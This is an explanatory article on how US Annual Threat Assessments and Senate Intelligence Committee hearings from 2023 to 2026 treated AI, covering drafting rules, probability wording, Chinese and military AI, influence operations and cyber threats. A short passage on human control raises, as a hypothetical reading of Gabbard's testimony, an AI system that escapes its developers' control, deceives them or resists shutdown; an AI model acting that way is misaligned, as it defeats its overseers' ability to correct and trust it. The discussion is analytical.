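# AI in the US Annual Threat Assessment and the Senate Intelligence Committee's Worldwide Threats Hearings, 2023–2026

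## How the assessment is written and the hearing is run

The Annual Threat Assessment ("the assessment") is an unclassified report in which the US intelligence agencies, known collectively as the intelligence community, jointly describe threats to the country. The community includes the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA); the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications; the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the military; and parts of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the agencies, publishes the assessment every year through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Each spring, at the worldwide threats hearing, the agencies' chiefs present it to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence ("the committee"), which oversees their work, and take senators' questions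 in public.

From 2023 to 2026, artificial intelligence was one of many subjects in the assessments and hearings, alongside the war in Ukraine, China's military, drug cartels and Iran. What the public could learn about AI depended partly on procedure, because the DNI has wide discretion over what goes into the report and each senator has very little time to ask about it.

### The legal duty

Congress made the report mandatory in December 2020, through Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2021. The provision is now in the U.S. Code under the heading "Annual reports on worldwide threats." It requires the DNI to prepare an assessment of worldwide threats in coordination with the heads of the other intelligence agencies, and to send it to the intelligence and armed services committees of both chambers by the first Monday in February each year.

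The law requires little else. It lists no topics, so it does not require a DNI to write about AI, China or elections, and it sets no penalty for lateness. In 2026 the deadline was 2 February, but ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is dated March. ODNI released it to the public on 18 March, the day of the hearing, according to its *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

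The report must be unclassified. A classified annex may accompany it, but "only for the protection of intelligence sources and methods", meaning the people, intercepted channels and techniques through which the agencies learn things. Suppose, for example, that the agencies believe a foreign army has begun choosing targets with a language model. The public text can state that judgment but cannot include the intercepted message behind it. It will probably also omit the unit's name and the date, because the foreign government could use such details to work out how the Americans knew. As a result, readers cannot judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

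The law does not let the DNI move a passage into the annex for being politically awkward. But it lists no required topics, so a DNI who would rather not discuss something in public can leave it out altogether.

### Who drafts it, and under what rules

Public accounts of the drafting give little detail. The introduction to the 2026 report attributes the text to the "collective insights" of the intelligence community. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The US Intelligence Community's Report* (2026) names ODNI and the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts under the DNI, as the coordinators. It lists the CIA, NSA, DIA and FBI as participants. The Ukrainian service is describing the process from outside, but its account is consistent with the statute.

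The analysts all work under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It requires them to separate information from assumptions and judgments, describe the quality of their sources, consider rival explanations, and state where a judgment departs from earlier published analysis. They should also tell readers when agencies differ significantly. The directive bars analysts from shaping their work to suit a policy, and analysts who suspect that someone has politicized their work can complain to ODNI's ombuds, an independent official.

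Much of this does not appear in the public report. Under the directive, readers should learn how reliable the sources are and where the gaps lie, but secrecy tends to remove those details. Outsiders are left mostly with the wording of the judgments to compare from year to year.

### What "likely" means

The directive sets a fixed scale for that wording. An analyst who expresses a probability must use terms from one of two sets, both tied to the same percentages.

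| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes how solid the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are, not how likely the event is. For example, someone who has examined a coin closely can say with high confidence that heads has a roughly even chance. To keep readers from confusing the two, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

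Tulsi Gabbard, the DNI in 2025 and early 2026, told the committee in March 2026 that AI innovation "will likely accelerate" cyber threats. On the official scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and adding "will" does not change that. This leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that the acceleration does not happen, which is a good deal more doubt than most listeners would hear in the phrase.

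It is less clear what the percentage applies to. "Accelerate" could refer to the number of intrusions, the speed at which attackers find software flaws, or the damage they do, and without a stated rate nobody could later score the forecast. The 2026 report as a whole focuses "primarily" on the next year, so a listener can infer a rough horizon. But under the directive, analysts should be more specific, addressing the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome so that others can check whether they were right.

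There is also reason to doubt that anyone calculated a figure. The directive governs analytic products, and an opening statement is a speech based on one. A former practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, an intelligence and national security publication, reports having written and edited thousands of assessments, of which only "a tiny percentage" used the directive's framework. The writer says analysts often use "likely" because it reads better than a number. This is one person's experience, but it suggests treating 55 to 80 percent as the word's prescribed meaning rather than as an estimate someone made.

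### How the hearing runs

Section 617 also requires the DNI to testify on the report in open session if the committees ask, along with any other agency heads the committees choose after consulting the DNI. Testimony that would expose sources and methods can be given in a closed hearing immediately afterwards.

The committee's chairman comes from the Senate majority and the vice chairman from the minority. The heads of the CIA, FBI, NSA and DIA attended all four hearings from 2023 to 2026, and in 2024 the State Department's intelligence chief joined them.

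| Hearing | Chair | Vice chair | DNI | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Mark Warner (Democrat) | Marco Rubio (Republican) | Avril Haines | William Burns (CIA), Christopher Wray (FBI), Gen. Paul Nakasone (NSA), Lt. Gen. Scott Berrier (DIA) |
| 11 March 2024 | Mark Warner (Democrat) | Marco Rubio (Republican) | Avril Haines | William Burns (CIA), Christopher Wray (FBI), Gen. Timothy Haugh (NSA), Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse (DIA), Brett Holmgren (State Department) |
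| 25 March 2025 | Tom Cotton (Republican) | Mark Warner (Democrat) | Tulsi Gabbard | John Ratcliffe (CIA), Kash Patel (FBI), Gen. Timothy Haugh (NSA), Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse (DIA) |
| 18 March 2026 | Tom Cotton (Republican) | Mark Warner (Democrat) | Tulsi Gabbard | John Ratcliffe (CIA), Kash Patel (FBI), Lt. Gen. William Hartman (NSA, acting), Lt. Gen. James Adams (DIA) |

Different people represented the NSA and DIA at the 2026 hearing because President Trump had fired both agencies' directors since the previous one. Warner complained that the two agencies had then gone months without a leader.

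The 2026 hearing followed the usual order. In Rev's transcript, *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26* (2026), Cotton speaks for about five minutes and Warner for about thirteen. Gabbard then gives an opening statement on behalf of all the agencies, as Haines did in 2023.

The DNI submits a written opening statement and delivers a spoken version, and the two can differ. The written text from Gabbard (2026) includes an early passage on the country's "enviable geostrategic position", which she credits to the president's National Security Strategy. At the hearing, she skipped that passage and added a reminder that she was conveying the intelligence community's assessment and "not my personal views or opinions". Anyone quoting a DNI on AI therefore has to check which version the words come from.

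Cotton's rules for 2026 gave each senator one seven-minute round of questions, in order of seniority among those present at the start, alternating between the parties. He would allow no questions after a senator's time ran out. *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes Intelligence Authorization Act* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025) records a 15–2 vote, which suggests the committee has 17 members, so full attendance gives just under two hours to cover all threats. Answers count toward the seven minutes. A senator who asks about AI therefore has less time to ask about Iran, and a long answer can use up most of what is left. With only one round, senators have no second turn to follow up on a vague reply.

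The closed session follows the open one on the same day. In 2023 Warner planned to start it immediately afterward. In 2026 Cotton said it would start 30 minutes after the open session "begins" (presumably "ends"), according to Rev's transcript. The closed session produces no public transcript, so when a witness offers to discuss an AI question there, the public record doesn't include that discussion.

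Senators may also send written questions after the hearing, and the committee can print the answers with the official record. The record of the March 2024 hearing, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2025), lists one set of written answers, from Holmgren to Senator James Lankford. The contents page of the 2023 record, the committee's *Open Hearing* (2024), lists none. Both volumes are dated the year after the hearing, by which time an answer about AI may well be out of date.

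### Who sets the order of topics

The law prescribes no order of topics, so the DNI chooses it. In 2026, Gabbard told the committee that the assessment followed "the structure of priorities" in the president's National Security Strategy, "starting with threats to our homeland and then ...". Nearly six minutes into her statement, she was still discussing migration, drug cartels, gangs and Islamist terrorism. In 2023, Haines began with competition among great powers and problems that cross borders, mentioned that rapidly emerging technologies made both harder, and went straight on to China, "our unparalleled priority".

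A topic's position in the 2026 report is poor evidence of how dangerous the analysts think it is. If AI comes late, that may only mean that the White House strategy put other topics first.

It is debatable whether following the president's order of priorities is proper under Directive 203. Under the directive, analysts must not shape their analysis to advocate "a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint", but they are also supposed to be useful to the officials they serve. Following the president's order is useful to those officials and need not involve advocacy, because a judgment about Chinese AI can stay the same wherever it appears. Leaving a topic out is harder to defend in this way, and Warner objected at the hearing that the 2026 report contained nothing on foreign attempts to influence American elections.

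The chairman and vice chairman use their opening remarks to announce the senators' own agenda. In 2024 Warner described AI as accelerating cyberattacks and misinformation, and asked every witness to report how ready their agency was for "these technology-based challenges". In 2026 neither he nor Cotton mentioned AI in his opening remarks. Cotton talked mostly about Iran, Venezuela and reform of the agencies, and Warner about elections, the FBI and the Iran war.

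### Changes in office since March 2026

Gabbard has since resigned. Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, to also serve as acting DNI. On 2 June, Warner attacked the choice as a threat to the agencies' independence (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *At Senate Intelligence Hearing, Vice Chairman Warner Blasts Appointment of Bill Pulte*, 2026). The reporter David DiMolfetta writes in *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director* (2026) that Pulte cut the staff of ODNI, the office that coordinates the assessment.

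The permanent successor is Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission who was then the US attorney for the Southern District of New York. Warner first responded on 11 June, calling Clayton "a capable public servant" but questioning the timing of the announcement (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump later tried to delay the nomination (Associated Press, in ABC7 Los Angeles, *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as nation's intelligence director*, 2026). The committee questioned Clayton on 15 July and advanced his nomination six days later over Democratic opposition (CBS News, *Senate committee advances Jay Clayton's nomination for intelligence chief over Democrats' opposition*, 2026). The full Senate confirmed him on 28 July by 51 votes to 47, along party lines (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton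 as director of national intelligence*, 2026). He took the oath in early August.

In October Trump also made Clayton the White House "AI czar", with a lead role in domestic technology policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). News came in November that he would also run the White House cyber office until the Senate acts on Kirsten Davies, the nominee for national cyber director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). If he keeps these posts into the new year, the next assessment will come from an office whose head also leads the administration's AI policy. Directive 203 gives analysts some protection if a superior pressures them over their judgments about AI. It gives them less say over whether those judgments appear in the public report, because the DNI largely makes that choice.

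Control of the committee is changing too. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026 and will hold 56 seats, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Pope (2026) reported in *Both Virginia senators likely to be chairmen of important committees* that Warner is in line to chair the committee again. As chair, he would decide how many rounds of questions the senators get. Clayton's first assessment is due by law on 1 February.

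## What the assessments say about China's AI, military use and human control

Clayton's analysts will have four earlier assessments to build on, and AI has a different place in each.

### AI's place in the reports

In 2023 ODNI discussed AI alongside biotechnology in a short passage on new technologies on page 26, after the chapters on China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, climate change and health. In 2024 it mentioned AI in the foreword and covered it at greater length under the heading "Disruptive Technology". ODNI cautioned in the introductions to both reports that the order of topics did not necessarily reflect their importance.

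ODNI dropped both that warning and the technology chapter in 2025, Gabbard's first year. The 2025 report organizes threats "by actor or perpetrator", beginning with drug traffickers and terrorists, so its material on AI is in the chapters on individual countries.

The 2026 report again has a separate section on technology. Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, lists technological challenges as one of the report's three parts, along with the homeland and "diverse threat vectors". AI is far more prominent than in the two previous reports, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), which quotes ODNI calling it a "defining technology for the 21st century". Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees a "structural shift" in how the United States frames technological rivalry. Some of the change is in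 layout, since the 2025 report had no technology chapter but already contained the boldest claim about Chinese AI in any of the four reports.

Attention to AI did not rise steadily in the DNIs' opening statements either. Haines (2023), in *DNI Haines Opening Statement on the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment*, called the spread of new technologies one of "two indirect threats" worth highlighting. Haines (2024), in *DNI Haines Opening Statement As Delivered on the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment*, mentioned AI in connection with China's economy and with influence operations. The statement Gabbard submitted in 2025, published by ODNI, mentions AI once, in a list of industries that also includes older computer chips and medical supplies. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, gave AI two paragraphs of its own, after the Arctic, and also discussed it in a passage on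 cyber operations.

### China's aims, strengths and weaknesses

The reports and statements from all four years present China as a serious technological rival, but they differ in how much they discuss AI itself and the obstacles China faces.

| Year | China's aims | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Self-sufficiency; leadership in technology and its standards | Fast-improving AI and data analysis; more top supercomputers than the US | Export controls on chips; a slowing economy |
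| 2024 | To be a science and technology superpower, with AI among five priority fields | State money; leading firms in image and voice recognition and surveillance | No access to the machines that make the most advanced chips |
| 2025 | To displace the US as the most influential AI power by 2030 | Subsidized production at large scale and low cost, in AI and other industries | US controls on advanced chips |
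| 2026 | More technological power, along with political, economic and military power | Talent, data, government funding, global partnerships, adoption at scale | None in Gabbard's statement |

In 2023 the China chapter had one line on AI, at the end of a passage on influence operations and with no example. ODNI wrote that China was "rapidly expanding and improving" its AI and its analysis of large datasets, and that these capabilities "could expand beyond domestic use". In 2024 ODNI repeated the first half almost word for word but replaced the possible expansion with a stated use, "for intelligence operations". ODNI gave no reason for the change in the public text.

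The 2023 report is more specific about computing power, which developers need to train AI models. China had 173 of the world's most powerful supercomputers in June 2022, against 128 in the United States. It might also have had two exascale machines, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, though nobody had officially acknowledged or independently tested them. Export controls, however, were pushing China toward simpler, mass-produced chips. The analysts thought a slowing economy might force Beijing to choose between technology and other spending, but mostly "on the margins".

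The 2024 report has much more on AI. According to ODNI, China was trying to speed up its technological development through investment, talent recruitment, collaboration with foreign scientists, intellectual property theft and illicit purchases. One state-owned enterprise had signaled it would invest at least $13.7 billion in emerging industries, including AI. ODNI described Chinese AI firms as "already world leaders" in voice and image recognition, video analysis and mass surveillance. It made no such claim about the general-purpose models that write text and code, which by then were the center of the competition with the United States.

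They also described the main obstacle, which was chip production. Chinese factories could make 7-nanometer chips, a fairly advanced generation, with equipment they already had. But they would struggle to make cutting-edge chips in large numbers and good quality without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique manufacturers use to print the finest circuits. The report mentions this in connection with phones and cryptocurrency mining, but it matters at least as much for AI, because training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips. Haines made the link to AI more directly when she told senators that Xi Jinping was counting on AI and other technologies for growth and was "increasingly concerned" that the United States could interfere.

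By 2026 the assessment's emphasis had shifted from developing AI to adopting it. According to Defense One, the report said China "is driving AI adoption at scale" at home and abroad, and credited its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. A country can put AI into more factories, hospitals and foreign ministries than any other without having the best model or leading in research.

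### The 2030 judgment and the 2017 plan

The March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment said that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to "displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030", as quoted in Arab News' *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*.

"Almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent on the official scale, and here it applies to the existence of a strategy. The sentence includes no estimate of how likely the strategy is to succeed, so the judgment would still be correct if China fell far behind by 2030.

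Readers could also have largely reached this judgment from public sources. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Luong (2024) described a state "megaproject" that began in 2018 under the same "New Generation" name. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26* gives the same 2030 goal and notes that Premier Li Qiang introduced another program, "AI Plus", in March 2024.

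The intelligence community words China's goal differently from the published plan in two ways. It uses "displace the United States" where the plan's goal is to lead the world, but the United States was ahead, so China could not lead without displacing it. It also uses "most influential", which is broader than leading in research and harder to measure.

The case for the judgment is stronger than this suggests. Governments publish many plans that they don't fund or take seriously, and secret sources could help analysts tell whether China's leaders are serious about this one. If the agencies had such evidence, readers can learn from "almost certainly" that the plan is more than rhetoric. But readers can't tell from the public text whether the agencies had it. ODNI's 2025 statement describes the testimony as drawing on intelligence collection, open sources, the private sector and analysts' expertise,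 but doesn't specify which sources support which claims.

Much of the other material on Chinese AI could also have come from open sources. The 2024 report cites a state company's announced investment, a diplomatic initiative on AI governance that China had publicized, and Chinese researchers' enthusiasm for AI in drug discovery. The claim about AI for intelligence operations is the most likely to rest on secret intelligence, and it is one of the shortest. On the public evidence, the passages on China's AI mostly summarize known facts and add the agencies' endorsement, which has some value for a senator who wants an agreed starting point but much less for someone who already follows Chinese AI.

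The 2026 phrase, "most capable competitor", is more modest. Gabbard ranked China first among America's rivals in AI but did not place it ahead of the United States. In 2025 she had called China "our most capable strategic competitor" in general, and in 2026 she applied the label to AI specifically. She did not estimate the size of the gap or when China might close it.

In December 2026 that ranking still looks right. The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. China remains competitive despite the chip controls.

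Influence is harder to predict. China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify without going through the developer. A foreign company or government may prefer a free model it can run on its own machines to a slightly better one it has to rent from an American firm. If enough of them do, China could become more influential in AI than the United States without ever having the best model. The 2025 report's wording allows for this, and the 2026 report's emphasis on adoption and partnerships is consistent with it. But the passages quoted in the press include no measure of "influential" or "adoption at scale". Without one, officials in 2030 will be able to argue either way about whether China reached its goal.

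### From research to the battlefield

The claims about military AI became more concrete each year. In 2023, ODNI wrote only that large-scale simulation and data analysis could "influence the future battlefield".

In 2024 ODNI said that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were "researching" AI for missile guidance, for detecting and identifying targets, and for autonomous systems. It said the PLA was also developing, and in some cases already deploying, technology to process information at "machine speed" so that commanders could plan and act faster.

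Procurement records suggest that the PLA was by then doing more than research. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and identifies 1,560 organizations among the winners. That many suppliers implies an effort well beyond a few military laboratories. But a contract notice only records a purchase, and cannot show whether the product worked or whether a unit ever used it. Intelligence might fill that gap, but the 2024 report does not do so publicly.

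The assessments' treatment of Russia changed more sharply. The 2024 report discusses Russian AI mainly in connection with deepfakes used in influence operations. By 2025, according to Defense One, the analysts were more concerned about Russia's pioneering use of AI in combat, particularly against drones. Drone defense is a natural early use for AI because a defender has to spot a small object, decide whether it is a drone and aim at it, sometimes within seconds, and then repeat the process for the next one. Software can do parts of that faster than a person. The war in Ukraine also gave Russia a constant supply of real drones to test against, which China lacked because it had not fought a recent war. The 2024 report says more generally that China's lack of recent combat experience probably weakens the PLA.

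None of this was in the statement Gabbard submitted in 2025. Its passage on Russia covers nuclear weapons, cyber operations and satellites.

In a passage quoted by Defense One, the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment said that AI "has been used in recent conflicts to influence targeting and streamline decision ..." and that this marked "a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare". Gabbard repeated the first statement at the hearing but left out the second, and spoke of risks that "could manifest on the battlefield".

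"Influence targeting" could mean that an AI system searches drone footage for vehicles, or that it combines the footage with intercepted calls to suggest which vehicle belongs to a commander. The system might also rank the suggestions for an officer to approve, or select a target with no officer involved. The sentence covers all of these uses, though their risks are quite different. Because it mentions no conflict or country, it applies equally well to the United States and its allies, though a reader of a report on foreign threats might assume that an adversary was doing the targeting.

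### AI as a weapons designer

The most alarming line on weapons design is in the 2024 report, where ODNI listed deepfakes, misinformation, and "the development of AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons" among the "unintended consequences" of progress in AI. CyberScoop put the sentence near the top of its coverage.

The analysts did not explain how AI would produce a chemical weapon, but most of the explanation is on the same page of the report, which describes how machine-learning models speed up drug discovery. The models predict how a candidate drug might behave in the body, so chemists spend less laboratory time on compounds that won't work. A drug company can use a prediction that a compound is poisonous to rule it out, but someone looking for a weapon could use the same prediction to select it. That person would still have to make, stabilize and deliver the substance,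 and a list of candidate molecules helps little with that.

It is hard to tell how seriously the agencies took this risk in 2024. In *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, Taylor (2024) read the report as expressing concern that AI and biotechnology could widen access to weapons of mass destruction. But the chemical weapons passage, two pages later, is about governments and others using chemical agents against opponents and does not mention AI. The biological weapons passage doesn't mention AI either, although it covers gene editing and other new techniques. If the analysts had thought AI was changing the chemical threat in the near term, they would probably have said so in the chemical weapons passage. The report's line about AI and these weapons reads more like an example of what might go wrong than a finding.

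In 2026 Gabbard was vaguer. She told the committee that AI "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design", which could refer to chemical weapons or to aircraft. She separately described chemical and biological warfare as a growing threat, but did not connect it to AI.

### Whether humans stay in control

In 2023, Haines gave the broadest warning about the technology itself, saying that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could shape norms for their use, protect privacy and "prevent dangerous outcomes that they can trigger". The 2023 report makes the same point in nearly the same words. The threats it then describes all come from people, such as adversaries who collect data on Americans and foreign intelligence services that buy advanced tools, although "dangerous outcomes" could also include an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

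In 2024 ODNI kept the sentence but weakened it. It now said the pace of development made it "challenging" to shape norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics, and it dropped the phrase about preventing dangerous outcomes. This may be a retreat, or an editor may have replaced a vague phrase with specific dangers, since computer viruses and chemical weapons appear two paragraphs later. Both are dangers from people using AI. "Unintended" there seems to mean that the technology's inventors did not want the result, rather than that an AI system pursued it.

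The structure of the 2025 report made such a warning harder to include. The report assigned every threat to an "actor or perpetrator" and listed only criminals, terrorists and states, so it had no obvious chapter for a malfunctioning AI system.

Gabbard came closest to the subject of human control in 2026, when she told the committee it would be critical that humans "remain in control of how AI is used" and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". The first phrase concerns people who misuse AI, but in the second the machine itself is the threat. That goes further than anything Haines said in her two opening statements to the committee.

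How much further her statement goes depends on whose machines Gabbard meant. An enemy drone that picks its own targets would "autonomously violate" American interests while working as its designers intended. Her words could also describe a different problem, an AI system that deceives its developers or resists being shut down. The report supports the military reading, since Defense One describes its warning as one about autonomy in warfare, with a call for careful human engineering to reduce the dangers before broad deployment.

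Gabbard did not introduce this sentence with "The IC [intelligence community] assesses", the phrase she used for the surrounding claims about China's standing and AI's rapid progress. The sentence is a recommendation, and it uses "may" rather than a term from the official probability scale. She gave no example of a system that had escaped human control and did not explain how one might.

The AI passages in the 2023 to 2025 reports fairly clearly attribute the danger to what states, criminals and other people do with the technology. The warning in the 2026 report is a partial exception, but it is too brief to count as an analysis of AI acting against its developers' wishes. Defense One found that the report presents AI "less as a discrete actor or capability" than as a force shaping the threats from states and terrorists.

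The agencies' job may explain some of this. They watch foreign threats, so an American company losing control of its own model is mainly a matter for other parts of the government. But if a Chinese company lost control of its model, that would fall within the agencies' job, especially if the model could break into American networks. None of the four opening statements mentions that possibility.

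## What the assessments say about AI in influence operations and cyber attacks

The assessments describe two main ways a foreign adversary could use AI against Americans short of war: influence operations and cyber attacks. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort by a foreign government or group to shape opinion or votes in another country. The intelligence community's public warnings about AI in influence operations peaked in 2024 and had nearly disappeared by 2026. Its warnings about AI in cyber attacks increased, though more in Gabbard's testimony than in the report itself.

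### Influence operations from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 ODNI added a section on digital authoritarianism and "malign influence" to the assessment. It expected foreign states' misuse of digital technology to become "more pervasive, automated, targeted, and complex" over the next few years, and probably to outpace efforts to protect digital freedoms. Most of the section is about governments that censor, watch and threaten their own citizens, including critics abroad. ODNI expected these governments to learn quickly how to use automated surveillance and "identity resolution", which links scattered records to one person. It covered influence operations in a single bullet point, writing that many autocrats were trying to improve their image abroad, stir up unrest in some democracies and sway voters.

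The section never mentions AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only about three months before the hearing, so generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request) was new to most readers. The closest the report comes to the subject is ODNI's warning, in the technology passage, that data on Americans could make adversaries' influence operations and cyber attacks more effective. An adversary with enough data can send different messages to different people, and AI makes it easier to decide who gets which message.

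By 2024, ODNI's warnings included generative AI. ODNI wrote in the foreword to that year's assessment that the contest between democratic and authoritarian governments "exploits technological advancements", including AI, "to gain stronger sway over worldwide narratives". The assessment again had a section on repression, in which ODNI said that states were "growing more sophisticated" in digital influence operations, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ODNI also expected governments to use generative AI against their critics abroad, according to Defense One.

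The report said China's influence activity was becoming more sophisticated, "including experimenting with generative AI", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. ODNI also thought China might try to influence the 2024 US elections "at some level", to sideline its critics and magnify social divisions. The report said Russia was using AI to make deepfakes (realistic fake video, audio or images) and was working on ones that could fool experts.

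ExecutiveGov (2024), another trade publication, summarized the assessment as a warning that China, Russia and Iran might interfere in US elections "by means of generative AI". That is a stronger claim than the China passage MeriTalk quotes, where ODNI said separately that China might try to influence the elections and that it was experimenting with generative AI. ODNI did not predict in that passage that AI would make the attempt succeed.

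The concern about AI in influence operations is understandable. These operations used to need people who could write convincingly in the target country's language, and clumsy grammar often gave them away. A language model can write hundreds of fluent, slightly different posts, and an image model can generate faces for the fake accounts that publish them. The operation still has to get real people to see and believe the posts, which is harder than producing them. None of the passages quoted in the press includes an estimate of how much AI-generated content helps with that.

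Haines raised the use of AI in influence operations in her opening statement in 2024, a year when more than 60 elections were due around the world. The committee held a separate hearing on election threats on 15 May 2024, where she called Russia the most active foreign threat to the coming US elections. She also said AI was helping foreign groups produce authentic-looking, tailored messages faster, in greater volume and in more languages.

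The 2025 report, from Gabbard's first year, covered the subject more briefly. Defense One found that it mentioned Russian deepfakes without describing their purpose or effects. The report made one new claim about China, that the PLA "probably plans" to use large language models to create fake news and imitate personas. It still discussed American elections, and said that Moscow probably considered its attempts to influence them worthwhile whatever the result, because they made Americans doubt the electoral system.

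### The 2026 omission

The 2026 report does not discuss foreign attempts to influence American elections, although 2026 was a midterm year. ODNI lists "disinformation and influence operations" among the tools Russia uses to exert pressure short of war, but doesn't connect them with AI or American voters. The report's AI section says that generative AI can create "realistic video and audio" and has attracted global interest, but does not mention that someone might use such material to deceive people.

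Warner twice raised the assessment's omission of foreign threats to US elections at the hearing. In his opening remarks, he said that for the first time since 2017 the assessment included "nothing, nothing about adversary attempts to influence American elections", according to Rev's transcript. Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn't address foreign threats to US elections* (2026) also called this the first such omission in nearly a decade.

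Warner connected it with the closing of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress had required ODNI to create. The center coordinated the agencies' work on foreign election interference and made sure warnings reached the rest of the government. Warner said Gabbard had eliminated it and had no designated official coordinating the response to election threats. He added that the committee had spent months asking for legally required briefings on foreign threats to the midterms and had received no reply.

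During his questions, Warner asked Gabbard whether she was saying that there was no foreign threat to the midterms. She answered that the report "matches the prioritization of threats" the president had laid out. When Warner asked for a yes or no, Gabbard said the intelligence community "has been and continues to remain focused" on intelligence that shows a potential foreign threat, and he interrupted her. Warner said that since she had provided no reports, he would conclude that "there must be no foreign threat". He clearly did not believe this, because he had said earlier that the threat had not disappeared. Neither of them mentioned AI in the exchange, which took about 75 seconds.

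Gabbard gave a fuller defense later, when Senator Angus King asked why the report had so little on climate change. She said that covering every driver of problems such as migration would make the assessment "extensive and voluminous", so it concentrated on the president's priorities and on matters where the United States could take "operational action". ODNI similarly advises caution in the foreword about the idea that every problem in the world threatens the country directly or matters equally.

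There is a good case for this position. The law leaves the choice of topics to the DNI, and a public report is only one way to pass on a warning. The agencies can brief Congress in secret, or tell state election officials about a particular operation in time to respond. A public warning can also do some harm. The agencies judged in 2025 that Russia gains whenever Americans doubt their elections, and a vague official statement that foreigners are interfering may add to that doubt. Gabbard did not make that argument at the hearing. When she announced in August 2025 that she was winding down the center, she argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the intelligence community.

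But lack of space is a weak explanation. ODNI included the number of icebreakers in Russia's Arctic fleet (42) and the size of a Chinese nature reserve at a disputed reef in the same report, and a sentence on elections would have been shorter than either passage. The November elections also fit the report's priorities, since it puts threats to the homeland first and mainly covers the coming year.

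Gabbard had also just told Warner that Congress had made ODNI responsible for election security, to explain why she was present when the FBI seized 2020 election ballots in Fulton County, Georgia. If that responsibility justified her trip, it is hard to see why the assessment did not include a paragraph on foreign threats to the next election. The argument that the agencies can warn people in other ways holds only if they do so, and Gabbard did not respond to Warner's complaint about the missing briefings.

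Warner has the stronger argument on whether the subject belonged in the report. He also said the omission meant that the intelligence community was "no longer being allowed to speak honestly". That may be true, but he presented no earlier draft containing a passage that was later removed, and no analyst who had objected. A senior official may have stopped analysts from speaking by vetoing the subject. But ODNI could also have left it out without anyone stopping them, either because drafters guessed that it would be unwelcome or because they followed the White House's list of priorities, which did not include elections.

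The omission left readers without the agencies' public judgment. It does not show that foreign governments lost interest in American elections or that the agencies stopped watching them. The 2024 report described China as experimenting with generative AI. The 2026 report, published when much better models were available, did not say whether those experiments had led to anything. Defense One noted the contrast with the 2024 hearing, where several witnesses had discussed AI's use in elections and propaganda.

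### Cyber attacks

The assessments linked AI to cyber attacks later than to influence operations. The 2023 report's passage on cybercrime covers ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but doesn't mention AI. In 2024 ODNI listed AI-generated computer viruses among the technology's unintended consequences, without citing a case. The 2025 report said the PLA also planned to use language models to "enable attack networks", an unclear phrase that the report does not explain.

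The 2026 report's section on cyber threats is more than a page long and does not mention AI. In the section on AI, ODNI says that AI has the "potential" to "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations". This claim is weak because ODNI doesn't say whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, and because both were already using AI by March 2026.

Gabbard went further at the hearing. She predicted that AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats and said it would "increasingly shape cyber operations", with attackers and defenders both using it to work faster and more effectively. She cited a case from August 2025 in which "cyber actors" used AI for data extortion against targets that included government bodies, healthcare and emergency services, and religious institutions. The example is also in the prepared text that ODNI published, but not in the report.

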